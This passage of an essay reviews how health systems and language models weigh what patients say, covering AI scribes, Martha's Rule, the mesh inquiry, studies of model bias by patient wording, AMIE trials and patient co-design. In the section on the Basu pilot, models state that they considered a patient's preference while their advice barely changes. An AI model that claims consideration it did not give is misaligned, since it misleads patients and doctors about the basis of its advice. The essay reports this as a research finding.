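The draft leaves out much of this by design. According to *Clinician as editor* (2024), an essay in the *Lancet*, notes exist to record visits, support diagnosis and continuity of care, let doctors communicate, protect them legally and get them paid. "Breathing through cloth" does little to serve most of these purposes. A system that learns from good conventional notes will learn to replace the phrase with "dyspnoea", as the doctor did.

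Still, a transcript is a poor substitute for a note. At an ordinary speaking pace, a 26-minute visit runs to almost 4,000 words, which no colleague in an emergency department will read. Some patients will say less if they know the hospital is keeping every word. Transcripts also contain errors. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that a widely used speech recognition system made up whole phrases in about 1% of recordings. It did so more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder that can make it hard to tell their story, apparently because they pause for longer.

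Doctors may also lose a chance to think through a case when a scribe writes the note. In an interview with AAOS Now, the surgeon Peter Schilling and the machine learning scientist Brandon Hill, who had worked on the knee X-ray shortcuts, discuss how scribes may affect doctors' reflection and their ability to pull a case together. In Michigan Medicine's *The AI is listening*, from October 2026, experts also want closer examination of how scribes are used. If a doctor would connect the flight and the breathlessness only while writing the note, the patient could miss a diagnosis even when the scribe's draft is perfect. No study described here has tested this.

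### Pelvic mesh

Whole health systems can also fail to take in what patients tell them. For about two decades, surgeons in England treated many thousands of women for incontinence and prolapse by placing a plastic mesh in the pelvis. Some of the women developed severe, lasting pain, and in some the mesh cut into nearby organs. In 2018 the government asked Julia Cumberlege, a member of the House of Lords, to review how the health system had responded to patients' reports of harm from mesh and two medicines. The medicines were valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm a baby in the womb, and Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test that families blamed for birth defects.

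Cumberlege's team heard from more than 700 people for *First Do No Harm* (2020). The report describes women whose doctors had dismissed their pain as normal or imaginary, sometimes for years, and calls the health system "disjointed, siloed, unresponsive and defensive".

It was also unclear how many women mesh had harmed, because the health system recorded operations but had no register that linked each woman to her implant and followed what happened to her. The best available figures came from hospital data. Kim Keltie and colleagues (2017) traced 92,246 women who had mesh put in for incontinence and found a recorded complication in 9.8%. They thought the true figure was probably higher. Their data would not have included the pain of a woman whose GP sent her home with painkillers, or of one who had given up telling anyone.

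The evidence of harm varied in strength across the three cases. Research has established that valproate causes birth defects and developmental problems. For Primodos, an expert group concluded in 2017 that the evidence did not show it caused birth defects, a conclusion many families reject. Cumberlege's team did not try to settle the cause, but argued that the authorities should have acted on the warnings about Primodos in 1967, while the question was still open. Patients' reports can justify withdrawing a product that has easy substitutes long before they can prove it caused the harm.

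Cumberlege's team recommended a database of every implanted device and registers of patient outcomes, including patient-reported outcomes. Such a register would have let researchers calculate the rate of problems that patients had reported in hundreds of separate complaints.

### Martha's Rule

Unlike the mesh patients, who needed someone to hear them over years, Martha Mills had only days. She died in 2021 at age 13, after a bicycle accident injured her pancreas and she developed sepsis in hospital. Her family had told staff that she was getting worse. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

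Martha's Rule, which English hospitals began to introduce in 2024, has three parts. Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Any member of staff who thinks colleagues are not responding to a patient's decline can ask a different team for a review. Patients, families and carers can ask for the same review by phoning a number that the hospital advertises, without having to persuade a doctor who has already disagreed with them.

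Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) gives the latest total as more than 19,000 calls from September 2024 to July 2026. The most detailed breakdown, in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), stops four months earlier:

| Who called, to March 2026 | Calls | Share that concerned acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
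| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment. So about 19% of calls of every kind changed the care of a patient who was getting worse. Another 3,340 calls were useful because they raised a clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a problem with medication. By the end of April, transfers had passed 600 and other treatment changes had passed 2,100, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026).

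Hospital staff calculate an early warning score from heart rate, temperature and other signs to detect deterioration. NHS England compared these scores with 2,255 calls about deterioration. In 81% of the calls, the patient's last score beforehand would not have triggered a review, and more than two-thirds of those patients then had a transfer or a change in treatment.

This is good evidence that callers notice things the score misses, but it doesn't mean that the score misses 81% of deteriorating patients. When the score triggers a review, a doctor usually comes and the family has no reason to phone, so the calls come mostly from cases where it didn't. It is also unknown how many patients would have got the same treatment a few hours later. NHS England warns against using the figures to compare the score with the calls.

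Hospital staff called Martha's Rule helplines nearly 2,000 times, going outside their own teams to get a patient seen. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) quotes Martha's parents, who took the calls as evidence of "some doctors' resistance to being challenged". Donna Ockenden's review of maternity care in Nottingham, which examined the experiences of 2,500 families, also found that senior clinicians silenced junior staff and that women's complaints went unheeded. The government extended Martha's Rule to maternity wards when the review came out in June 2026, and A&E departments are due to have it by March 2028.

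A phone number helps only the people who know about it and feel able to use it. In a survey of 2,047 people in September 2025, 32% had heard of Martha's Rule, and people with more education were four times as likely to have heard of it. An evaluation at three hospital sites found barriers for older people, people with cognitive impairments, and those who speak little English, among others. In March 2026 there was about one call for every 1,300 admissions. The daily question about how patients feel may reach more of the people who would never phone, because staff have to start the conversation. When that question prompted the call, 80% of the patients were transferred or had their treatment changed.

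## How language models weigh what patients say

Hospital staff usually reduce a patient's account of how they feel to a line in a note. A large language model can take in the whole account, so "it feels like breathing through cloth" no longer has to be coded as a number before software can use it. This removes one reason for setting patients' stories against data, since the stories can now serve as data. But a model may still give a story too little or too much weight. Researchers can't look up that weight, so they have to find it by changing what the patient says and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

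These studies mostly tested models that are now out of date. A result from 2024 shows what can go wrong, but not how often it goes wrong with the models patients and doctors use today.

### The same illness in different words

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) retold each of 1,000 cases from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, in several voices without changing the facts. They tested 12 openly downloadable models on the cases, and all 12 were less accurate when the patient spoke in a "marked" voice, such as one that reflects the speaker's social or cultural background. The models made 26% more errors, and their accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points. Together, these figures imply a drop from about 63% to just over 53%.

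Asking the models to reason step by step and warning them against bias removed only about a fifth of the loss. Having a model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical case and then answer from that version halved the loss. A doctor does much the same when turning the stairs and the cloth into "short of breath on exertion, 3 days", so this result gives some support to converting stories into clinical language.

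However, an exam question can't show what a patient's story adds, because its author has already chosen the facts that lead to the right answer and included them all. The patient's voice can then only make the question harder. The woman's long flight on Monday would help a model only if the author had thought of it. The models tested were also fairly small. The larger ones didn't lose noticeably less accuracy, but the test left out the strongest commercial models.

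Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested smaller changes of style. They took 61 questions from invented cancer patients and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, then made versions with typos, extra spaces, text in capitals, or a more uncertain or dramatic tone. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered every version. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, the researchers subtracted that ordinary variation.

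Changing the style of a message altered the models' advice on whether the patient could manage at home in about 7 more cases per 100 than asking the same question again did. The increase was 13 per 100 for dramatic wording and 10 per 100 for uncertain wording. Wrong advice to stay at home rose by about 4 cases per 100 on average, and by about 6 with dramatic wording. Typos altered the advice about as often as the other changes did, but reduced the recommended care less.

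Kidd and Carel's stereotypes of ill people included "the drama queen", and these models recommended less care for people who wrote dramatically. Another possible explanation is that the rewriting made some patients sound less ill. The researchers had a small language model write the dramatic versions and checked them by hand, but a measure of emotional tone rated them slightly less negative than the originals.

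The changes in style also affected women more than men. With most of these changes, the models were more likely to wrongly tell women not to see a clinician. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed the signs of gender, asked each model to guess it, and compared the patients it guessed were women with those it guessed were men.

In a separate test on exam cases, some in simulated conversations, every alteration, whether a swapped gender or text in capitals, lowered diagnostic accuracy by roughly 7 points. The effects of such different changes were oddly similar, perhaps because the models had partly memorised the published questions and any alteration made them harder to recognise.

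Judging the models fairly would also require comparing them with clinicians. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) points out that existing medical tests of language models can't provide that comparison. Wording sways clinicians too, as Goddu and colleagues found with their two notes about a man with sickle cell disease.

### Hospital notes and Reddit posts

In February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a much larger study in the *Lancet Digital Health*. They gave 20 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, more than 3.4 million prompts to measure how often they accepted false medical claims. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the material came from real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by doctors. One discharge note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold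 milk.

Overall, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, gives rates of 46.1% for claims in discharge notes and 8.9% for claims from Reddit. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the claims, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B accepted about 64%. Models with extra medical training generally did worse than general-purpose ones.

These results don't show that models trust doctors five times as much as patients, because the source, the style and the type of claim all changed together. The Reddit myths included putting garlic in the rectum, and a model has probably read many warnings against well-known myths like these. The cold milk advice sounds harmless, and few people have bothered to refute it. The models also rarely accepted false claims in the short cases, which doctors had written too, so a doctor's authorship can't be the whole explanation.

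The claims were also all about medicine, such as what to drink for a bleeding gullet, rather than patients' accounts of being ill. Patients have no special authority on medical claims. A model is right to reject the garlic remedy, but this doesn't show how it would treat a statement like "I haven't been able to climb the stairs since Tuesday."

Science-Based Medicine reports that Omar and colleagues called the low Reddit figure encouraging because patients usually write informally. It would be less encouraging if informal writing itself made the models more likely to reject any claim. The acceptance rates cover only false claims, so a model that rejected every claim written informally, including true ones, would get a perfect score.

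Part of the study kept the claim fixed and changed only who supported it. When the prompt said that a senior clinician endorsed the claim, acceptance rose only from 32% to 35%. When it said that many people supported the claim, acceptance fell by almost 20 points. Presenting the claim as the patient's own in the same way would have tested more directly whether models discount patients.

Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims, so current models may well do better. Omar suggests that hospitals and developers rerun the test on the next generation of models to see whether the rate falls.

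### Telling, asking and answering

A model can also give poor help to a patient who tells it very little. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, terrible headache. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The trial ran from August to October 2024.

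The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and searched the conversations for any mention of a relevant condition. This makes it possible to see where the right answers went missing:

| Share naming at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model during its conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
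| Participant at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Accuracy in naming a relevant condition fell by an average of about 26 percentage points between the scenario and the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Participants without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do next, and most participants in every group chose wrongly.

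The first loss occurred partly because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message lacked information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to the model's questions. One participant withheld facts on purpose to test the model's suggestions. But the models also contributed to the loss. Two people described symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

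The second and larger loss came after the model had given a relevant suggestion. The models offered about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed about 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, so they did barely better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. A patient who can't tell which of two suggestions fits needs the model to explain how to tell them apart or to ask another question.

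These participants were acting, which limits what the trial can show about patients' accounts. They had read a paragraph about a headache and were paid £2.25, so they had no lived experience to draw on and little reason to persist. Someone with the headache would know more than the paragraph contained, but might be too frightened or in too much pain to type it.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of questioning people with real symptoms. Through the Fitbit app, they randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a list of possible diagnoses. Two of these asked the standard questions doctors learn (when it started, where it hurts, what makes it worse), and two chose their own questions. The study ran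 from June 2025 to April 2026.

Breda and colleagues counted a list of five possible diagnoses as accurate if it included the one the person later reported getting from a clinician. Accuracy was about 28% higher with the interviews than with the user-led conversations. The difference between the standard questions (77.5%) and the model's own (72.1%) could easily be chance. These figures depend on what people remembered of their diagnosis, and only 1,228 participants reported one.

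This result complicates the humanities scholars' claim that the teller should decide what is relevant, because patients who led the conversation got worse diagnoses. Patients gave more information in the interviews, where they could still answer in their own words. For diagnosis at least, patients seem to do best when they are allowed to talk and then asked good questions.

The researchers also gave 517 of the transcripts to doctors, whose lists of diagnoses were less accurate than the chatbot's. But the doctors could only read the transcripts, and they might have asked different questions if they had spoken to the patients. The comparison shows that the model reasoned well from a given account, not that it was better than doctors at getting one from a patient.

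### AMIE's interviews with 100 patients

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is the best-known attempt to build a model that takes a medical history. Its questions are based on the possible diagnoses and the information still missing. Before giving its assessment, it summarises the history and invites the patient to correct it, a step that ordinary consultations often omit.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried AMIE on real patients at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. A hundred people with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand, while a doctor watched on a shared screen. Each patient's own doctor then received the transcript and a summary. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for about the first 50 patients and on the faster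 Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest.

The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation, though one corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. Eight weeks later, a panel worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and first on the list for 55. Doctors who didn't know whether the work was AMIE's or the clinic's rated the two sets of diagnoses about equally, but found the clinic's treatment plans more practical and cheaper.

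The 90% figure probably overstates AMIE's accuracy somewhat. For 52 of the patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the panel relied on the judgement of a doctor who may have read AMIE's list before the appointment. Doctors who had read the material said in 57% of their surveys that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. AMIE tended to be more accurate for the patients without a confirming test, which could be because the list influenced the doctors or because those patients had simpler illnesses.

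The patients were also an easy group in some ways. They spoke English, had a computer, and were seeking care for a single problem that was neither psychiatric nor an emergency. Since every patient talked to AMIE, the study can't show whether it made them better off.

In interviews, patients said that AMIE helped them organise their story and gave their doctor a specific description instead of the usual checklist. Doctors said that these patients arrived with a clearer account, so they could spend less of the visit gathering facts. The supervisors praised how AMIE steered unfocused stories towards the important clinical details. Charon might worry about this steering, because a patient who is led back to her breathing may never mention the husband upstairs. But the patient's doctor would at least start the appointment with the breathing covered, and might have time to ask about her life at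 home.

In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients who kept diaries for four weeks and found that they used language models both to understand medical information and to communicate with their clinicians. A language model may therefore have already helped shape the account a patient brings to the clinic.

AMIE's other recent results come from simulations. Google reports that AMIE matched 21 primary care doctors overall at managing disease in a blinded study with actors, and Palepu (2026) describes a randomised study of simulated video consultations, in which AMIE can also use what it sees and hears. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial with the American provider Included Health that will test conversational AI on participants from across the country. Random assignment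 should make this trial much better evidence than the Boston study.

### Acknowledging a preference and acting on it

None of these studies tested how models weigh a patient's account of what matters to them, which is where the patient's word counts most. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, ran a small test of this on newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1). Basu wrote two cases, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort, and added a sentence or so of stated preference, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". Each case had 12 versions with different preferences, on matters such as risk, cost and the burden of treatment, and one version with none. Each model saw every version of both cases once, for a total of 104 trials, and rated how aggressive its own recommendation was from 1 to 5.

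In every trial, the model's output included a statement that it had taken the patient's preference into account. On average, a preference moved a model's rating by only 0.5 to 1.1 points. That is 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift, which is 4 points, rather than the 3% to 7% that Basu reports. When Basu could predict which way the patient's preference should move the rating, DeepSeek-R1's rating moved that way every time, and Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5% of the time.

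It is hard to say whether these shifts are too small. A man with chest discomfort probably needs a heart tracing whatever his views on side effects, so some advice shouldn't change. Claude and Gemini also started at 2 when the patient had stated no preference, which left only one point of room for a patient who wanted gentler treatment. The difference between models is more worrying. GPT-5.2 started at 3.5, so switching from Claude to GPT-5.2 changed the advice by 1.5 points, more than a patient's stated preference typically did with any of the four models.

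Basu tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to do better, on the chest case only. Making it list the patient's values before it reasoned didn't help. Making it score each treatment against those values moved its advice in the right direction slightly more often, but the difference could be due to chance.

Basu accepts that the study is a pilot, with two cases and one run of each version. The models also rated aggressiveness themselves. But the study identifies a failure that patients and doctors would find hard to spot. If a model wrote that it had considered the woman's wish to keep climbing the stairs to her husband, few people would think to ask what it would have recommended if she hadn't mentioned it.

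### When the patient and the record disagree

A patient might tell a chatbot that her doctor stopped her tacrolimus, while an AI scribe's note says "Continue tacrolimus." None of the studies above tested a model on a patient's account that contradicted the clinical record, so they can't show which one a model would follow.

*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) provides some indirect evidence. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and other models on medical cases with parts missing. Accuracy fell most without the physical examination or the test results, and less without the patient's history. In ordinary practice the history seems to matter more, since Breda and colleagues cite older studies in which it provided the basis for 75% to 80% of diagnoses. Perhaps the models underuse the history, but the answers to exam questions often depend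 on a test result, and relying on the results would then be sensible.

The same researchers found that GPT-4o was easily swayed by confidently stated opinions. When a patient's account conflicts with the clinical record, the model's answer might therefore depend on which is worded more confidently. A record that reads "Continue tacrolimus" sounds more certain than a patient who says "I think she said to stop."

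The Boston study came closest to a real disagreement between patient and record, though by accident. Two people had to leave the study because they raised topics it excluded, a pregnancy and a mental health problem. In both cases, the clinic's record gave a different reason for the visit from the one the patient wanted to discuss. AMIE learned the real reason by talking to them, whereas a tool that read only the record would have prepared the doctor to discuss the wrong problem.

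A direct test would give a model the same two statements twice and swap their sources. In one version the patient reports that a drug was stopped and the note contains an instruction to continue it. The other version reverses this. A model that follows the note both times is weighing the source and ignoring what each source is in a position to know. If the drug is tacrolimus, though, the model shouldn't follow either one, because a patient who wrongly stops could lose a transplanted organ and one who wrongly continues could suffer serious side effects. The model should point out the contradiction and tell the patient to phone the clinic before the next dose.

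## What changes when patients help to design a tool

Developers have to decide whether a tool will point out a contradiction like the one over tacrolimus or follow the note without comment. They make many such decisions before the tool reaches any patient, usually without involving patients. Involving them might change the tool, or it might only make people more willing to accept it, since a patient may trust a tool more after hearing that other patients helped design it. To show that patients changed the tool, we need to find a decision that would have been different without them, which is harder than finding participants who were satisfied.

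### Consultation, co-design and shared control

"Patient involvement" can give patients very different amounts of power. *Critical conversations*, an article on chatbots that take medical histories in children's intensive care, cites four modes of participation from Delgado and colleagues (2023): consult, include, collaborate and own. In consultation, patients comment on a tool that others have planned. In co-design, they help decide what the tool is for and how it works. Patients can also share control over deployment, helping to decide whether a tool is built or used at all.

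AI4HF, a European heart-failure project, shows how consultation can work. AlphaGalileo reported in 2025 that patients in its working groups wanted advice when they had a problem such as breathlessness, not just another calculator of their chance of hospitalisation or death. According to the European Society of Cardiology, the project involved more than 200 people in its first two years, and patients and clinicians later gave feedback on the first version of a "risk prediction tool", particularly its visual design. That version may also have offered advice, but comments on a tool's layout come too late to change what it predicts.

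*The ethical application of artificial intelligence in digital health*, an article about pulmonary hypertension, argues that co-design has to happen before developers set the outcomes, categories and goals. It also argues for including carers, since they often monitor symptoms and respond to alerts. If patients had joined the design of NarxCare after its makers had chosen its goal, for example, they could have improved the warnings on the screen, but doctors would still have had a score aimed at cutting prescriptions.

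Shared control is rarer. In a guest blog for Understanding Patient Data, two NHS patients and an ethics lead describe the committee that has reviewed proposals for four years at the AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare, a British consortium that develops and deploys medical AI. Patients sit on it alongside clinicians, scientists and data protection experts. A patient on such a committee can object to a tool's purpose as well as its wording, though she probably did not help to design it.

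### Eleven patients redesign a heart-failure tool

A European project is developing an AI tool to predict cardiovascular risk, which could help doctors decide whether someone in an emergency department can safely go home. In *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design*, Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues (2026) report on 11 people with heart failure who had a chance to redesign it. The patients took an online course and attended a webinar on AI, then met for two days, in five sessions built around FUTURE-AI, a set of principles for trustworthy medical AI. At the end, two groups separately designed their ideal tools.

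Both groups changed who the tool was for. The project had planned it for clinicians, but the patients wanted one they could use themselves. They also asked for information about the whole person as well as the test results from that day. They wanted the risk described in plain terms instead of as a number, with clear next steps, and no prediction when the model couldn't make a reliable one. Patients would choose how much explanation to see. Because the prediction concerned their own risk of death, the groups added emotional safeguards.

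In Hummel's terms, the patients had redefined the problem, whereas in a consultation they would have been asked to improve the solution. The original problem remains, because a doctor with a crowded waiting room still has to decide tonight whether the woman on the stairs can go home. A tool that tells her when to come back serves a different purpose, so the project may need both tools.

Meeting the request for whole-person information would be expensive. A model can't learn how much living alone or caring for a husband upstairs matters from records that don't mention it, so the developers would have to collect new data and wait for outcomes. The research on self-rated health suggests that some of this information would improve predictions. Some of it might not, but it would still matter when the doctor and patient decide what to do.

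Withholding unreliable predictions would be easier, provided the developers can tell which they are. The tool would probably withhold predictions most often for the kinds of patient who were rare in its training data. Having no prediction would be better for them than having a wrong one, but they would get less help than everyone else, so the developers should count how often the tool withholds a prediction, and for whom.

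Eleven people can't show what most people with heart failure want. Even if they had been a random sample and all of them had preferred words to numbers, as many as 24% of all patients could still prefer numbers, because a random group of 11 would then include none of those patients about one time in 20 (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). They probably didn't resemble a random sample, since participants had to be well enough for a course and two days of meetings. People may also want different things in a calm workshop than in an emergency department at midnight.

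The agreement between the groups is some evidence that the design didn't come from one persuasive participant. But both groups had taken the same course and worked through the same principles, and people who have just learned about trustworthy AI will probably ask for explanations and reliability. Patients invited to design their ideal tool may also tend to design one for patients.

Some of the ideas don't need majority support, however. Whether a tool should stay silent when its prediction is unreliable doesn't depend on who suggested it or how many people agree. Like the early long COVID accounts, the workshop can show that a need exists, and a survey can then measure how common it is.

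### Whether patients are better off without the number

Patients' request to drop the numbers is the one most likely to do harm. Peter Knapp and colleagues (2004) told 120 British heart patients about a possible side effect of a cholesterol drug, either in words or as a percentage. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put their chance of getting it at 34% on average, while those who read the equivalent 2.5% put it at 8%. Removing numbers to avoid frightening patients may therefore frighten them more.

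A word like "low" reflects the developers' judgement of how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a tool describes a patient's risk of dying within a month as "low" whenever it is below 5%. She might accept a 1% risk to get home to her husband but refuse a 4% one. If the tool labels both "low", the developers have made that choice for her by picking the cut-off.

Still, the patients' complaint was reasonable. A bare percentage gives a patient nothing to act on, and a person who reads "9%" in a hospital bed may take in very little else. The patients also wanted to control how much they saw. As a compromise, the tool could show them the next steps first and keep the number one tap away, while the doctor always sees it. Researchers could randomly assign patients to either version and compare how well they understood their risk and whether they came back when they should have.

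### How often a patient's idea reaches the tool

It is too early to say whether the workshop changed anything. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues, two of whom belong to the European Society of Cardiology's Patient Forum, say that the designs will feed back into the project, and their membership may help. The patients themselves warned that one workshop isn't enough and that funding and rules often stop patients' ideas from reaching the final tool. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues cite a figure that 85% of participatory AI projects involve people only once during development. People who are asked only once never find out whether their answers made a difference, and a developer can easily collect such answers mainly to satisfy a funder.

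Heaney-Huls and Dullabh (2026), in *Patient Engagement Strategies and Challenges in Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed documents and interviewed researchers from 12 decision-support projects funded by a US government agency. Some groups of patients were underrepresented, and participation in group sessions was limited. Developers could not always turn patients' feedback into changes, and projects lacked the staff and resources to interpret it.

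That last problem bears on the objection that co-design costs too much. A two-day workshop with 11 patients probably costs little compared with building and testing a risk tool. The larger expense is the staff time needed to turn "see me as a whole person" into a list of inputs. A project that pays for the workshop but not for that staff time wastes most of its money.

Heaney-Huls and Dullabh also found that technology meant for patients was little used and didn't fit well into people's daily lives. So involving patients doesn't guarantee that a tool will be well received either. Heaney-Huls and Dullabh interviewed researchers rather than the patients who had taken part, and those patients might have named different problems.

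### Stanford's patient panel

Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital system, asks a panel of patients about AI tools it is considering. Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026) write in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* that clinicians, data scientists and ethicists dominate decisions about such tools in American healthcare, and patients are largely excluded. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, runs the panel with Danton Char, an anaesthetist who studies bioethics.

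HEAL-AI's patient panel has 14 members, according to Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance*, but the lab's own page, *Patient Partner Panel*, lists 10, who joined in autumn 2024. According to that page, the members came from an existing volunteer programme, were trained in the basics of AI and are paid.

To assess a tool, the ethics team first writes a plain-English explanation of what it does, why its proposers think it will be valuable, how well it performs, and how it might affect patients and staff. Four panel members then join a video call with a moderator and think aloud about what could go wrong and how they would want the hospital to deal with it. The ethicists analyse the transcript, combine it with the views of clinicians and developers, and draft a report with recommendations for the hospital's leaders. Every panel member can read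 the draft and suggest changes. The example library in HEAL-AI's *Resources* includes reports on an AI scribe, a tool that helps radiologists write up scans, and software that predicts which insurance refusals are worth challenging.

Patients on the panel can question whether the tool should be in the clinic, as well as comment on its screen. But the panel advises and the leaders decide, so the patients do not share control. The people at the hospital who propose the tool have also chosen its purpose before the patients hear of it.

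Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford's Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* cites a news report that patients have influenced the hospital's decisions about technology, including on alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws. Hospital staff already know about alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings because there are too many, and they worry about missed diagnoses too. The concern about overnight blood draws is the most likely to have come from patients, because they are the ones woken up. Staff might need patients' help because, as Mello says, clinicians and managers can easily "fall in love with technological solutions".

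Stanford Health Policy doesn't say which decisions changed, or how. A hospital could easily record this by having its ethics team write down its recommendations before reading the patients' transcript, then note what it changed afterwards. Without that comparison, a sceptic can say the ethicists would have raised the same points themselves.

Mello, Char and two patients from the panel wrote that the patients' insights were "valuable" and "actionable" and that collecting them didn't delay assessments. They were judging their own programme, although the hospital's records could confirm the claim about timing. That claim matters because delay is a common excuse for leaving patients out.

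HEAL-AI reports that its panel members, who came from the hospital's own volunteer programme, differ in race, age, health and disability, and that some had long careers in computer science while others were new to AI. But they all get on with the hospital well enough to volunteer, so none of them is likely to have given up on doctors, as some of the women with mesh injuries had. Such a panel can still notice a badly timed blood test. It is a poor way to find out which patients a tool will drive away, and for that the hospital would have to ask people who don't volunteer.

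### Tools that start with the patient's own words

Some researchers have changed the tool's input. *HealthTale* (Smith, Chin and Munzner, 2026) presents software that turns a patient's free text into a timeline the patient can show a new doctor. The researchers worked with a digital health company's clinicians and based the design on 20 health stories from the internet, 22 that they asked people to write, and interviews with 11 patients and 6 clinicians. The patients' way of telling stories changed the design, but this was not co-design, because the patients supplied material and the researchers made the decisions.

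The software breaks a story into events. Each event has a title, free-text notes, a health concern, a type, and a start and end date. Seven of the eight types, such as symptom, test and diagnosis, would be familiar from any medical record. The eighth is "life event", for things like a house move or a new job. An event can also have no date, or be "current", or be "early", meaning that it seems from the story to have come before anything with a date.

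The woman on the stairs would fit into this quite well. Her breathlessness would be a symptom starting on Tuesday, with the cloth in the notes. Her flight would be a life event on Monday, and her husband a current concern. A doctor who saw the flight immediately before the breathlessness would have a good chance of thinking of a blood clot. The woman would still have to mention the flight, but nobody would have needed to plan a question about it.

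Thirty-four patients and three clinicians tried the tool. Smith and colleagues found that it helped patients to remember and organise their histories and to speak up for themselves, and that the clinicians could quickly understand the timelines. They call the evidence preliminary, which is fair with only three clinicians, and the study doesn't show that the tool improved diagnosis.

Goel, Mott and Ford (2026), in *The Labor of Storytelling*, studied what happens when AI helps patients tell their stories. They interviewed 21 American adults with chronic illnesses for about 90 minutes each. Every participant brought a real situation in which they had struggled to explain their health to someone, and worked through it with a prototype. A chatbot first asked about the illness, using topics adapted from Kleinman's explanatory models. It then listed the statements it had extracted. The participant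 chose which to keep, then picked an audience, such as a doctor or an employer, and adjusted the style.

Participants used AI to recall and order their experiences, guess how a listener might react, and rehearse difficult conversations. They went to other people with the illness for a different sort of support. Trusting the AI more didn't always lead them to rely on it more. In this account, AI helped participants polish their wording and also decide what an experience meant and which parts to present.

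This could weaken the account as evidence. Goel and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with 1,506 people, in which a language model's opinionated suggestions changed both what people wrote and the views they reported afterwards. An illness story might shift towards the typical case in the same way. If the woman's chatbot suggested "short of breath on exertion" and she agreed, the cloth would be missing from her account before the appointment began. A hospital's own model might then match the tidied account to the textbook description, but the match would be less reassuring than it looked because the chatbot had supplied the wording. Letting patients reject the extracted statements, as the prototype did, gives some protection, but keeping what they first typed would give more.

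### Simulated patients

Other developers propose to do without patients, at least at first. Panelyze, a system built on Anthropic's Claude, simulates patients discussing a research project, led by a simulated coordinator. Steele and colleagues, who proposed the system, point out that real panels include too many people from majority groups and too few from marginalised ones. They present the simulation as a first pass that should improve later work with people. *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* (Lammons, Wallis and colleagues, 2026) sets out this reasoning in order to oppose it.

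Simulated panels are practical because they can meet the same afternoon, in any combination of ages and backgrounds, and nobody has to travel. HTN (2025), a health technology news site, reports that professional coordinators at NHS Golden Jubilee, a Scottish hospital, rated feedback from simulated panels as comparable in relevance and value to that of human panels. Colin Berry, the hospital's research director, spoke of a hybrid model that would keep the role of lived experience.

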